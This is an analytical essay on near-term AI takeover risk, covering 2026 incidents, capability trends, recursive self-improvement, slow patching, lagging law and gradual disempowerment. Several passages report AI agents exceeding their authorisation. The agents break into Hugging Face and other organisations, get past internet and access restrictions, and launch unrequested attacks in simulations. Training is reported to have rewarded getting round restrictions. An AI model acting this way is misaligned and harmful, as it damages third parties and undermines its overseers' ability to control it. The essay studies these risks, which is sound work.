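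OpenAI says that the monitoring it has since installed would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That is encouraging, but detecting a known incident in hindsight is easier than detecting a new one. On 27 June the monitoring worked, but people decided to let the run continue.

### Other incidents

At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured security tests going back to April. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports that harmful software published by one of the models ran on 15 systems. Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident in September. These cases make it harder to blame the whole problem on OpenAI's engineering. They are weaker evidence about takeover, because a model in a badly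 configured test may attack a real target that it has reason to think is part of the exercise.

OpenAI's agents also accessed an Australian Medicare portal in June. OpenAI knew about it in August and reported it to the government in September. Access to one portal gives nothing close to power over a health system. The delay in reporting is more worrying than the access, because a government can't cut off an intruder it doesn't know about.

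The UK AI Security Institute has tested for the same behaviour in simulations. With OpenAI's cyber safeguards switched off, a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra completed an unrequested attack on targets outside its assignment in 29.2% of runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3%, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026). We can't infer from simulations how often this would happen in ordinary use. But the newer model did it more than four times as often, so being more capable did not make it more restrained.

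### A failed test or a warning

Many people see the Hugging Face breach as an engineering failure. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a former safety engineer at OpenAI, says that basic engineering practices could have prevented it, and that talk of autonomous machines lets OpenAI avoid responsibility. Olson (2026), in *Don't be seduced by the language of AI*, objects to calling the agents a civilisation or a conspiracy because this distracts from OpenAI's inadequate safeguards. *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2026) borrows the term "normal accident", which means a failure that complex systems can be expected to produce from time to time.

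The evidence for this reading is quite strong. The agents had a narrow goal in a hacking test with safeguards turned down. No model has ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one. A Hugging Face employee who worked on the company's investigation told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". Hugging Face's chief executive saw no malicious intent on OpenAI's part, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

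OpenAI also found that the instructions and software it uses in its products can make agents over 100 times less likely to compromise systems during the same test. A hundredfold reduction would have cut the July attack from 700 attackers to about 7. Those seven might never have found each other, but OpenAI's customers could together run far more agents than one test does.

The weakness of this reading is that the behaviour didn't begin in a hacking test. The first attempt that OpenAI describes in detail came on 8 May, when an agent was filling in a spreadsheet and couldn't open the files it needed. OpenAI also found that training had sometimes rewarded agents for getting round restrictions, and that agents did this more often as one training run went on. Missing files and expired passwords are common in ordinary work, so developers can't simply prevent agents from meeting impossible tasks.

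The other reading is that the incident was a near miss. One of the outside investigators, writing personally in Planned Obsolescence, calls it "a major warning shot" and thinks it might be the last we get. In September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, warned about what a swarm of agents could do. His essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that the frontier needed pacing. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary, though he pointed out that Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety concerns.

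Khlaaf's claim that ordinary precautions would have stopped these agents is compatible with Amodei's claim that a more capable swarm would be harder to stop. The incident is most relevant to takeover risk as evidence about whether a capable system would be misaligned and act on it. It shows that current training can produce hundreds of agents that knowingly exceed their instructions together, which makes misalignment hard to treat as hypothetical. It doesn't show that the agents would seek power for its own sake. It also doesn't show that they would succeed if they tried, since Hugging Face removed them from its systems within days.

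The incident counts against the idea that AI systems are dangerous mainly once organisations deploy them. The research model had no customers, and only a few OpenAI staff used it. But Narayanan and Kapoor's advice to limit each system's access and strengthen outside defences looks better after July, because the incident began on a shared server where OpenAI had given many agents the same credentials.

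### How quickly a developer can stop

OpenAI acted within days of learning what had happened. In the first hours of 20 July, its responders removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created and shut down hundreds of storage areas they had used for messages. By 23 July it reported having shut down all work involving that family of research models, and on 25 July it stopped all training and use of the model most responsible. It then found one more version still running and shut it down on 29 July. It therefore took nine days to be sure everything was off, even though the agents were not trying to survive.

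The later pauses were broader. On 18 August OpenAI said it had stopped some training of its latest models for two weeks. It held back its largest planned training run until 28 August and began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, so a developer can evidently pause for a few weeks without abandoning a launch. Anthropic also halted outside cyber tests and paused some of its riskier training for several weeks.

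On 20 September an agent in an OpenAI training run got past its internet restrictions and contacted an outside chatbot, according to Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). OpenAI stopped that run, and by 25 September it had said it would pause all other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. This was a clear improvement on July, when it took weeks to act on the warning signs, but the agent had still got past its restrictions after two months of work on containment.

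OpenAI then shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. In internal tests, the model didn't reliably stay within what it was authorised to do, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). This is the best evidence so far that a leading developer will hold back a commercial product, at least temporarily, over this kind of behaviour.

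Shelving a release keeps a model away from customers, but a takeover that started inside the company wouldn't require a release. The September pause is more relevant to that risk because it covered OpenAI's own use of its most capable models. Even that pause depended on OpenAI noticing the agent and choosing to stop. OpenAI had time to decide because the agents were trying to pass tests and had made no serious effort to hide from the people running them.

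## How long the capability limits may last

The agents that attacked Hugging Face misread their own situation, and their developer could switch them off. The argument for discounting near-term takeover risk holds only if weaknesses like these last until the end of 2030. Whether they last that long depends on how fast AI systems are improving, and on whether using AI in AI research will make them improve even faster.

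### The measured trends

GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, succeeded about half the time on software tasks that take a programmer about 30 seconds. A little over three years later, Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded about half the time on tasks that take about 12 hours, according to METR's measurements as Lee summarises them.

The estimated doubling time of the horizon depends on which models are included. In January 2026, METR estimated it at 196 days over the whole series since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. A later starting date leaves fewer models to fit a line through. Five months earlier, Greenblatt (2025) had put the doubling time at about 185 days for 2024 and 135 days for 2025 in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*. A larger set of tasks and a few strong models released late in 2025 made progress look considerably faster.

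Estimates of the doubling time from later in 2026 are mostly around four months. The UK AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) gives 4.2 months for METR's 80% horizon, and models were also ahead of the earlier trend on the institute's own hacking tasks. METR's older tasks couldn't measure horizons above 16 hours, so in November Kinniment and colleagues added much longer ones. Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026), citing The Information, reports that models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the doubling time is about 3.6 months. Those two figures are second-hand, but Newsroom America also describes continued exponential growth in some abilities.

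The research organisation Epoch AI combines scores from many tests into its Capabilities Index. The best score rose from about 126 for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Epoch estimates that the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. According to Naam, the 80% horizon doubled with about every five-point rise in the index among the models METR has tested. At 14 points a year, the horizon would double roughly every four months.

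The two measures agree, but they could be wrong in the same way, because both consist mostly of tasks that a computer can score. The index is also better at ranking models than at measuring how much they differ in ability. Nobody can say how much more useful work a model can do after a 10-point gain, particularly once the best models get nearly everything right on the older tests.

Small differences in the doubling time lead to large differences over four years. The table below extends two starting points by 49 months, from late November 2026 to the end of 2030. Results are in full-time human work.

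| Starting point | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 3.6 months |
|---|---|---|
| One working week (METR's test tasks) | 2.5 years | 250 years |
| 16 minutes (OpenAI's internal research at 80% success, on Naam's estimate) | 34 hours | 20 months |

The 250-year figure is only a calculation, since nobody could test a model on a task that long. But in three of the four cases, AI systems could do projects that take a person more than a year. Only the slow trend from the low starting point leaves a limit that would probably still offer much protection at the end of 2030.

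The low starting point adds only about 20 months of delay, because the 33-fold gap between OpenAI's real horizon and the benchmark estimate is about five doublings at four months each. Naam acknowledges that exponential growth closes such gaps quickly. His more important finding is that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the benchmark trend predicts. If that continued, the gap would keep widening and the limits might well last past 2030. But this finding is based on a few months of data from one company, and researchers may have given the agents harder work as the agents improved.

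### How AI research could speed itself up

In recursive self-improvement (RSI), a developer uses its AI models to write code and run experiments, so its next model arrives sooner. That model does more of the research, so its successor arrives sooner still. In the 80,000 Hours podcast episode *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Rodriguez adds that each round leaves less time to check a new model before it starts helping to build the next one.

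The loop's speed depends on how much each round shortens the next. Suppose the first new model takes 12 months. If each later model takes 25% less time than the one before, the total never exceeds four years, however many models the developer builds. If each takes only 10% less, the developer finishes four models in four years, the same number as with no speed-up. In reality, something would interrupt the faster series long before it ended.

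Research may also get harder as the easy ideas run out. Roughly, the rounds of improvement can keep getting shorter if doubling the research effort more than doubles the efficiency of AI software. Some published estimates suggest that it does. James Fodor, a cognitive science researcher, objects that these estimates come from four narrow fields, including image recognition and programs that solve logic problems. The data for the two fields closest to modern AI cover only ten and four years.

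A shortage of computing power could stall the loop in which AI speeds up AI research, even if good ideas were plentiful. Researchers test ideas by training models, so a company that suddenly had a million AI researchers would have to split the same chips among them. Ege Erdil, writing for Epoch in 2025, argued that most important advances in AI software take large experiments to discover and work only at large scale. If so, the shortage would be worse. But better researchers might use the chips more efficiently. Newman's *Lab vs. Life* describes a scenario in which AI systems watch every training experiment and stop the unpromising ones early.

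Experiments also take time. If testing an idea requires training a model for two months, faster thinking doesn't shorten the training. Developers can run some experiments side by side. Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. But an experiment that builds on another's result can't start until that result is in.

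A lack of data limits some skills more than others. Developers have improved models' coding and maths through reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts and training rewards the successful ones. This works well when a computer can check the answer immediately. Newsroom America notes that it is harder to use for choosing a new research direction, because people may not know for a long time whether the choice was good. A loop could therefore make models much better at running experiments while leaving people to decide which ones are worth running.

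Narayanan and Kapoor expect feedback from the real world to be slow, and self-driving cars are one of their main examples. Alexander, replying for the AI Futures Project, points out that teenagers learn to drive in a few months, and some are passable after 10 or 20 hours at the wheel. He argues that self-driving cars took decades because AI needs many more examples than people do, not because real-world feedback has to be that slow, and that AI may get better at learning from few examples. This is a good answer about driving, but it is less convincing about keeping control of a country's power supply while people try to take it back, because no human has learned to do that so quickly.

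### How much AI research AI does now

The best outside evidence on whether such a loop has started comes from the METR team that spent 11 weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), the team concluded that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, though the figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the change, and it tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI.

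Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 times when other companies' models are included. The 1.4 figure fits Naam's view that much of Anthropic's visible acceleration came from catching up with its rivals. He also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs seems to explain much of the acceleration. Outsiders cannot settle the disagreement because parts of METR's report are redacted.

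People still direct most of this work. Anthropic's staff told METR that their research progress comes mainly from people assisted by AI, and that AI has made few fully autonomous contributions so far. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said METR had concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training models on its own, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

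Anthropic's R&D Automation Index suggests that the capability limits are easing quickly. It estimates that the share of the company's AI research that Claude "leads" under human supervision rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. Anthropic acknowledges that its own models made the ratings. If Claude tends to overrate its own contribution, the estimated share is too high. A change in the rating model could also distort the trend.

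OpenAI said in September that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that does well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The claim may be true by that definition, but the definition doesn't include choosing what to study, and people still set the priorities. Help Net Security reported that more than half of the agents' successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range needed human intervention.

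Kirgis and colleagues tested more open-ended work in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026). They gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two unpublished conference papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. Two papers are a small sample, and Anthropic has released stronger models since. METR's trial of AI agents on a public model-training contest had a similar but milder result. The contest's maintainer thought about 70% of the agents' ideas were usable in principle, but that many weren't very original, according to The Decoder.

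### Why twelve times the labour might only double the output

In informal polls, Anthropic employees who used its best internal model estimated on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. METR regards the polls as very weak evidence. Yet even if every answer were accurate, they wouldn't contradict METR's finding that the company's progress had only doubled. Economists would describe the relationship with a production function:

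$$Y = \left[aK^{r} + (1-a)L^{r}\right]^{1/r}$$

Here *Y* is research output, *K* is computing power and *L* is research labour by people or AI systems. The weight *a* sets how much computing power matters, and *r* sets how easily labour can replace it. The earlier equation for code and human review had the same form, with *r* equal to −3.

Let *a* be 0.5, *r* be −1, and *K* and *L* both start at 1. If *K* stays at 1, the equation simplifies to

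$$Y = \frac{2L}{L+1}$$

With 12 times the labour, output rises to 1.85. As labour increases further, output approaches a limit of 2, because the researchers spend almost all their time waiting for chips.

The ceiling exists because *r* is negative. As *L* grows, *L* raised to a negative power shrinks towards zero, which leaves only the term for computing power. When *r* is positive, the labour term grows without limit and so does output. When *r* is zero, the equation takes a different form. With these weights, output is then the square root of the product of *K* and *L*, which also has no ceiling.

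| *r* | Output with 12 times the labour | Output with 1,000 times the labour | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 1.26 | 1.26 | 1.26 |
| −1 | 1.85 | 2.00 | 2 |
| −0.5 | 2.41 | 3.76 | 4 |
| 0 | 3.46 | 31.6 | none |
| 0.5 | 4.98 | 266 | none |

Nobody has settled what *r* is for AI research. Erdil, who thinks computing power will be a serious bottleneck, treats the value of *r* as an open question, and Anthropic's results fit more than one value. If AI multiplied research labour by 12 and that roughly doubled output, *r* is close to −1 and Anthropic is already near the ceiling. If AI multiplied labour by only 4, a value of zero fits equally well, and in that case there is no ceiling.

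Even if output has a ceiling, the ceiling would rise as AI companies keep buying more chips. With *r* at −1, doubling the computing power doubles the maximum output. The value of *r* might also rise if AI researchers learned to get the same information from smaller experiments.

METR saw no evidence of a major obstacle in algorithms, computing power or data over the next 12 months, which counts against the idea that progress can't get much faster than it is now. But its understanding of the possible obstacles changed several times during the assessment, and it isn't confident in that conclusion. Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic also redacted the analysis of bottlenecks.

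### The case for slow progress

Most of Narayanan and Kapoor's argument concerns how AI spreads, but their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute also gives reasons why AI methods might improve slowly. People who research AI tend to crowd around popular ideas, and for decades they neglected neural networks, the basis of today's systems. Narayanan and Kapoor also cite a study of more than a billion citations, which found that new ideas have more trouble breaking through in fields that publish more papers. If AI systems copied from a single model did the research, they might crowd together even more than people do, since they would all start with similar opinions about which ideas were promising.

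Narayanan and Kapoor expect the role of AI in AI research to grow gradually, with no single moment when recursive self-improvement begins. The AI Futures Project agrees there will be no sudden jump. Alexander compares the process to the face of Mount Everest, which is continuous but very steep. The two sides therefore disagree about how fast AI's role will grow, and gradual progress at Anthropic is compatible with both views.

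They also disagree about how much more capable AI could become. Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI won't do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting events such as elections, because so much of the outcome is random and good human forecasters are already near the limit. If they are right, a system planning a takeover couldn't foresee people's reactions much better than a good political adviser could. Newman sets out the possible reply that even human-level thinking might matter a great deal at the speed and scale of a data centre. A system that can't predict which of 50 officials will take a bribe could approach all of them, though any refusal might expose it.

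Erdil's case rests partly on revenue growth. In 2025 he estimated that people worldwide earn about $20 trillion a year in jobs that can be done remotely. At its recent percentage growth rate, the chipmaker Nvidia's revenue would reach that amount in seven or eight years. He expected growth to slow, as it did for internet companies after 2000. His median estimate was therefore about 20 years until AI could do all remote work, with a 30% chance of it happening within 10.

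The slowdown has not come yet. Erdil wrote that Nvidia's annualised revenue had been rising by about $20 billion every quarter. In August 2026 Fortune reported quarterly revenue of $96.2 billion, up 106% in a year, which implies that annualised revenue rose by an average of about $50 billion a quarter. Even if revenue kept doubling every year, it wouldn't reach $20 trillion until about 2032. Erdil's method therefore gives a date after 2030 for AI that can do every remote job, even without a slowdown. But a takeover wouldn't require AI that capable, so this only modestly supports the view that the limits will last.

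Fodor is more sceptical about the evidence for fast progress. He argued in 2025 that high scores on coding, maths and science tests don't establish that AI will soon match researchers in every important kind of thinking, because few people have checked whether the scores carry over to other work. He also suggested that a slowdown might already have begun, and said he knew of no case in which language models had significantly accelerated any part of science. Later events have contradicted the suggestion of a slowdown, and METR found at least a strong candidate for such acceleration at Anthropic. His criticism of the tests has held up better, since agents still do much worse on OpenAI's real research than their benchmark scores imply.

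### Current forecasts

The AI Futures Project gives the earliest dates of the main forecasting groups. In 2025 it expected AI to enter a self-improvement loop within 2 to 10 years. After METR's report, the project's director, Daniel Kokotajlo, wrote that the intelligence explosion (a very fast rise in ability through recursive self-improvement) seems to be coming in 2027 "after all", according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). Mowshowitz disagrees slightly in *Quickly, There's No Time*, putting the chance of having a system in 2027 that can fully automate AI research somewhat below 50%. He would be surprised, though, if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028, provided nobody slows development.

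Other forecasters give much later dates, often for different events. In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed AI experts and superforecasters (people with a strong record of predicting world events). Metaculus is a website that combines its users' forecasts.

| Forecaster | Event | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo (November 2026) | An intelligence explosion | 2027 |
| OpenAI's own target (September 2026) | An automated AI researcher | March 2028 |
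| Metaculus (July 2026) | "Weakly general" AI: one system passes set tests of conversation, language, school maths and a video game | August 2028 |
| Metaculus (July 2026) | General AI: one system passes harder tests, including assembling a model car | October 2032 |
| Erdil (2025) | AI can do all remote work | about 2045 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | AI outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2047 |
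| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | The same | 2050 |

The institute's dates assume that such AI arrives before 2100. Its panel's median estimate was an 80% chance that it would, so the median dates would be even later without this assumption.

Much of the spread in forecasts comes from differing definitions. AI could automate most AI research while remaining worse than a good divorce lawyer or primary school teacher, in which case Kokotajlo and the institute's panel could both be right. A definition that is easy to meet can also make large effects seem closer than they are. Metaculus forecasters gave a 95% chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" by 2040, but Narayanan and Kapoor think this forecast is a poor guide to AI's effects on the world because the question defines parity by exam questions in maths, physics and computer science.

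A takeover would require more capability than passing the weakly general tests, but probably less than meeting the institute's definition. AI wouldn't need to beat professionals in every office job to take over, so a median forecast of 2047 is poor evidence that the limits will last to 2030. Automated AI research is a better indicator of how long they will last, because it would shorten the time until someone built systems with the missing abilities, even though it wouldn't provide those abilities by itself.

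### How earlier forecasts turned out

Some forecasts of fast progress have failed. In August 2025, Greenblatt wrote that he had seen reasonably good arguments for very fast progress that year, which might have meant an 8-hour horizon by August. The best model's horizon was only about two hours. According to Naam, the original *AI 2027* scenario had AI doing tasks that take people months by late 2026. On METR's new tasks, the best models have reached a horizon of about a week.

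More recent forecasts have tended to underestimate the pace of progress. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) says she predicted on 14 January 2026 that the longest 50% horizon on METR's software tasks would be 24 hours at the end of the year, with an 80% chance that it would be below about 40. By March she already thought this much too conservative. If reports of a horizon of a working week are right, it reached roughly her upper figure a month before the end of the year, though METR had changed the tasks by then. Mowshowitz reports that Greenblatt expected AI to speed up AI research by only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, whereas METR estimates about twofold progress at Anthropic. The Forecasting Research Institute says that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

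People who were too slow to change their forecasts may now overcorrect. Mowshowitz worries that some forecasters now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome when it is only a possibility. He also thinks many of them should have changed their minds months earlier, since METR's report mostly confirmed what the companies had been saying.

The 40 hours that models seem to have reached is about 1.7 times Cotra's median. If a forecast were too low by the same ratio every year for four years, it would be too low by a factor of almost eight at the end of 2030. Someone who expected AI to handle two-month projects by then would instead face systems that could handle projects of more than a year.

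## When slow change adds to the risk

Underestimating AI progress is most dangerous for organisations that need years to prepare. A hospital that plans to replace its old computers by 2031 can't do it much sooner, even if AI systems can break into them by 2027. Slow organisations hand less power to AI, which is an argument for discounting the near-term risk. But slowness also delays repairs and laws, leaves people with little experience of AI, and makes it hard to remove an AI system once an organisation depends on it.

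### Repairs that come too late

Software companies fix security flaws by publishing patches, which customers then have to install. Attackers can compare the old and new versions to find the flaw, write an exploit, and look for organisations that haven't installed the patch yet. According to ITPro's *Cybersecurity in the age of Mythos*, Claude Mythos Preview can find the flaw and work out how to exploit it without a person's help. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) recommends that organisations first measure how long patching takes, then work out which delays prevent breakdowns and which come only from bureaucratic inertia.

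Many organisations were slow before such models existed. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report*, whose data end in November 2025, found that organisations had fully fixed only 26% of the critical flaws that attackers were already using, down from 38% a year earlier. The median time to fix such a flaw rose from 32 days to 43. The sample covered 13,000 organisations, according to Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026).

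The typical organisation had 50% more of these flaws to deal with in the second year, so the lower share fixed doesn't necessarily mean that organisations had become more careless. An organisation that fixed 38% of 100 flaws in the first year and 26% of 150 in the second would have fixed 38 and then 39. This calculation is rough because it combines a median with an overall share, but it suggests that organisations don't fix many more flaws when there are more to fix. If so, most of the extra flaws that AI finds will stay open.

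Hospitals are slower than most organisations to fix security weaknesses. Cobalt, which organisations hire to test their systems, found that healthcare organisations fixed 57.4% of serious weaknesses, against 80.2% in transport. Their median time to fix one was 58 days, SecurityBrief Asia reports. Cobalt's *Healthcare industry takes 8 months to resolve half of serious vulnerabilities* (2025) gives a much longer time, probably because it also counts weaknesses that nobody fixed. Organisations that hire testers presumably care more about security than those that don't, so the average hospital may be slower still.

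Attackers are often faster. Securin, a security company, says they exploit the median flaw in water systems within 11 days. Companies that sell protection have a reason to emphasise the danger, but even 22 days would be well under 43.

A simple model shows how these delays combine. Let *λ* be the number of such flaws that affect an organisation each year, *p* the days it takes to patch one, and *e* the days attackers take to exploit one. If *p* is larger than *e*, the average number of flaws open to attack at any moment is

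$$N = \lambda \times \frac{p - e}{365}$$

| Flaws a year | Days to exploit | Days to patch | Flaws open to attack at any moment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 11 | 43 | 1.8 |
| 20 | 1 | 43 | 2.3 |
| 40 | 1 | 43 | 4.6 |
| 40 | 1 | 8 | 0.8 |

The number of flaws is made up, and the 11-day and 43-day figures come from different groups of organisations, so the results are illustrative. Still, faster exploits make little difference to an organisation that was already slow. Having more flaws to patch makes a bigger difference, and patching in 8 days would more than offset both changes.

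AI is finding more security flaws. In about six weeks of testing, Mythos found 23,000 possible flaws and rated 6,202 of them high or critical. After seven weeks, developers had checked only about 1,900 of those. In November, *AI found widespread IoT vulnerabilities more quickly and cheaply than humans could* (Geller, 2026) reported similar success with internet-connected devices. Less skilled attackers may also gain this ability. People with little security training used Mythos to produce working exploits overnight, according to a health-sector paper summarised in *Anthropic's Mythos could amplify healthcare cyberattacks* (Becker's Hospital Review).

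Software companies can use the same models to produce patches faster. But as the security manager Daniel Bechenea points out in ITPro's *Why patching velocity matters as Claude Mythos supercharges vulnerability discovery*, this doesn't help their customers install them any faster.

The best reply is that patching times can fall quickly when somebody helps. In January 2025, Britain announced a service to scan its public bodies for flaws and alert them. Thirteen months later, the UK government's *Government cuts cyber-attack fix times by 84% and launches new profession* reported that the median fix time had fallen from 50 days to 8 for flaws in internet address records, and from 53 days to 32 for other flaws. These times start when the service sends its alert, so they exclude any time before anyone noticed the flaw.

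About 7,800 American infrastructure operators also improved, halving the time they took to fix the most critical flaws that attackers were using, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Remediation Times Drop Sharply as Cyber Hygiene Take Up Surges*. All of them had enrolled in a government scanning service, and the data end in August 2024, according to WaterISAC's *Cyber Resilience*. Operators that never enrolled may not have improved at all. AI tools could reach some of the weaker organisations. *AI scanning tools found security gaps at rail operator and hospitals* (DiMolfetta, 2026) describes an effort aimed at those with little money for security.

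Slow patching therefore adds to the risk of a takeover that begins with break-ins, because it gives an escaped AI system more computers to use and more places to hide. This will probably continue where nobody pays for help. Slow patching doesn't by itself let the system keep power, since a hospital can still restore its records and disconnect its machines.

### Laws that come after the harm

Before a law can deal with a new danger, somebody usually has to notice the harm, prove what caused it and persuade a legislature to act. An agency then writes the detailed rules. If this process takes four years, and the length of the tasks AI systems can complete keeps doubling every four months, then by the time the rules are finished, AI systems will be able to complete tasks 4,096 times as long as when the process began.

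It is not unusual for a cybersecurity rule to take four years to come into effect. Congress passed the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act in 2022, but its requirement that water utilities and other operators report serious incidents within 72 hours had still not taken effect in 2026, according to Tenable's *What water utilities need to know about cybersecurity compliance*. Wastewater plants have mostly had no federal cybersecurity rules. If an AI system had broken into a small waterworks in the summer of 2026, the Act would not yet have required the waterworks to report it, and the system could have used the same flaw to break into others.

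Existing laws cover some of the gap. Medical regulators can already act on a faulty device, whether or not it contains AI. The lag is worse where no agency clearly has authority, as with a developer's internal use of unreleased models.

Slow lawmaking can also prevent bad laws. In their reply to Thompson for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan recall that after the 1995 Oklahoma City bombing, the first draft of a Senate bill would have made it a crime to distribute any bomb-making information online. The American government also restricted exports of encryption software and wanted a way to read private messages. Courts and later governments undid the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of secure online banking and shopping. If the government had succeeded, defenders would be worse off today.

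This is a good argument for caution about banning a technology, but a weak one for delaying a duty to report break-ins, which restricts nobody's research. Kapoor and Narayanan also criticise the delay, pointing out that people on both sides of the AI debate want transparency, audits and legal protection for safety researchers, yet the federal government had taken no concrete action on any of these by May 2026.

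### Capability that nobody uses yet

A capability overhang is the gap between what existing AI systems can do and what people use them for. If models improve quickly while organisations change slowly, the overhang grows, and an organisation that adopts AI late has to deal with several years of progress at once.

Suppose a company's staff last worked with a model that could do one-hour tasks. If the length of task that models can do doubles every four months and the company waits three years to upgrade, its next model can do tasks of 512 hours, or about 13 working weeks. A company that upgrades every year reaches the same model in three steps, each an eightfold increase. Its staff have two earlier chances to find out what goes wrong when they give a model more to do.

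A late adopter could take its time unless something forced it to hurry. Torreggiani, Rogers and Chowdhury (2026), in *AI adoption should not outpace our ability to control it*, argue that the fear of losing a competitive advantage already pushes organisations to adopt AI faster than they can control it. An insurer that had avoided AI until a rival halved its prices might skip the trials it would otherwise have run. If many firms in an industry did this in the same year, they might give the same few models extensive access before anyone knew how to supervise them.

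Some AI adoption has been abrupt. Verizon found that 45% of employees regularly used AI on company devices, up from 15% a year earlier. Two thirds of AI users did so through accounts that didn't belong to their employer. Employees can therefore use AI a lot without their organisation gaining much experience of managing it.

Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that the economic effects will be sudden, because even if AI methods improved suddenly, building products and changing habits would take longer. In their original essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they cite a study in which 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

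Their argument is fairly convincing for the economy as a whole. Late adopters can also copy what earlier ones learned. The argument is less convincing for a single powerful organisation in an emergency, such as an army that is losing a war. A takeover might need only one or two such organisations, so the overhang could matter even if most firms took decades to change.

The overhang already matters for defence. An attacker can use a new model the day it comes out, while a hospital may take years to start using AI to look for flaws in its own systems. This part of the overhang helps only the attacker, and it would shrink if defenders adopted AI faster.

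### Dependence that is hard to undo

An organisation's routines and sunk costs slow the removal of AI as well as its adoption. Suppose a city's housing office lets an AI system assess applications, and officials check its decisions. Ten years later, most of those officials have left, deadlines are based on assessments taking a minute, and nobody remembers the old procedure. If the system then starts refusing people it should accept, the city can't just switch it off.

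*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) extends this idea of dependence to whole societies. It argues that economies, states and cultures have served people reasonably well because they have needed people to function. For example, a government that depends on taxes from its citizens' work has a reason to keep them healthy, educated and fairly content. If most of its money came from taxes on AI companies' profits, it would have less reason to listen to its citizens.

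The process could also reinforce itself. Companies that replace people with AI save money and can spend some of it lobbying for rules that make further replacement easier. Organisations that keep people lose business to those that replace them. No AI system has to seek power for this to happen. The Decoder's *Study warns* explains that people could end up richer but with little influence, or, in the worse case, unable to meet their basic needs.

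David Krueger, a co-author of the paper, thinks the process has begun. He says in the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) that people increasingly leave decisions to AI, even about whom to kill in war, and give up more power as AI takes over more of the economy. Other researchers also want people to prepare now, according to CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of*.

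The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh distinguishes decisive from accumulative existential risk. A decisive risk is a single overwhelming event, such as a sudden takeover by a superintelligent system. An accumulative risk builds up through smaller harms that weaken institutions, until society collapses from a shock it could once have survived. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) similarly treats sudden and gradual loss of control as separate risks, and notes that AI companies typically test their models for the sudden kind. A model could therefore pass these tests and still add to the gradual risk.

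The two kinds of risk can also combine. A country whose hospitals have unpatched computers and whose officials no longer know how to do their jobs without AI would be easier to take over, so a less capable AI system might be able to do it.

The argument for gradual disempowerment depends on AI becoming better than people at almost everything society needs. Narayanan and Kapoor expect work to change instead. Once machines can do a task, it becomes cheap, and people move to tasks that machines can't yet do, including some that don't exist today. On this view, AI could automate every present job and human labour would still be needed. Kulveit and colleagues would have to show that AI will take over the new tasks too, quickly enough that people never regain their bargaining power.

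Even if they are right, this route depends on organisations adopting AI, so slow adoption delays it. Most firms that use AI still use it to help people with their existing tasks, and it would be surprising if their dependence became irreversible by the end of 2030. For most organisations, inertia therefore lowers this risk in the near term and may raise it later, when there is more AI to remove. AI companies are an exception, because their engineers could come to depend on AI-written code within a year or two, long before the rest of the economy depends on AI.

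### What slow change does protect

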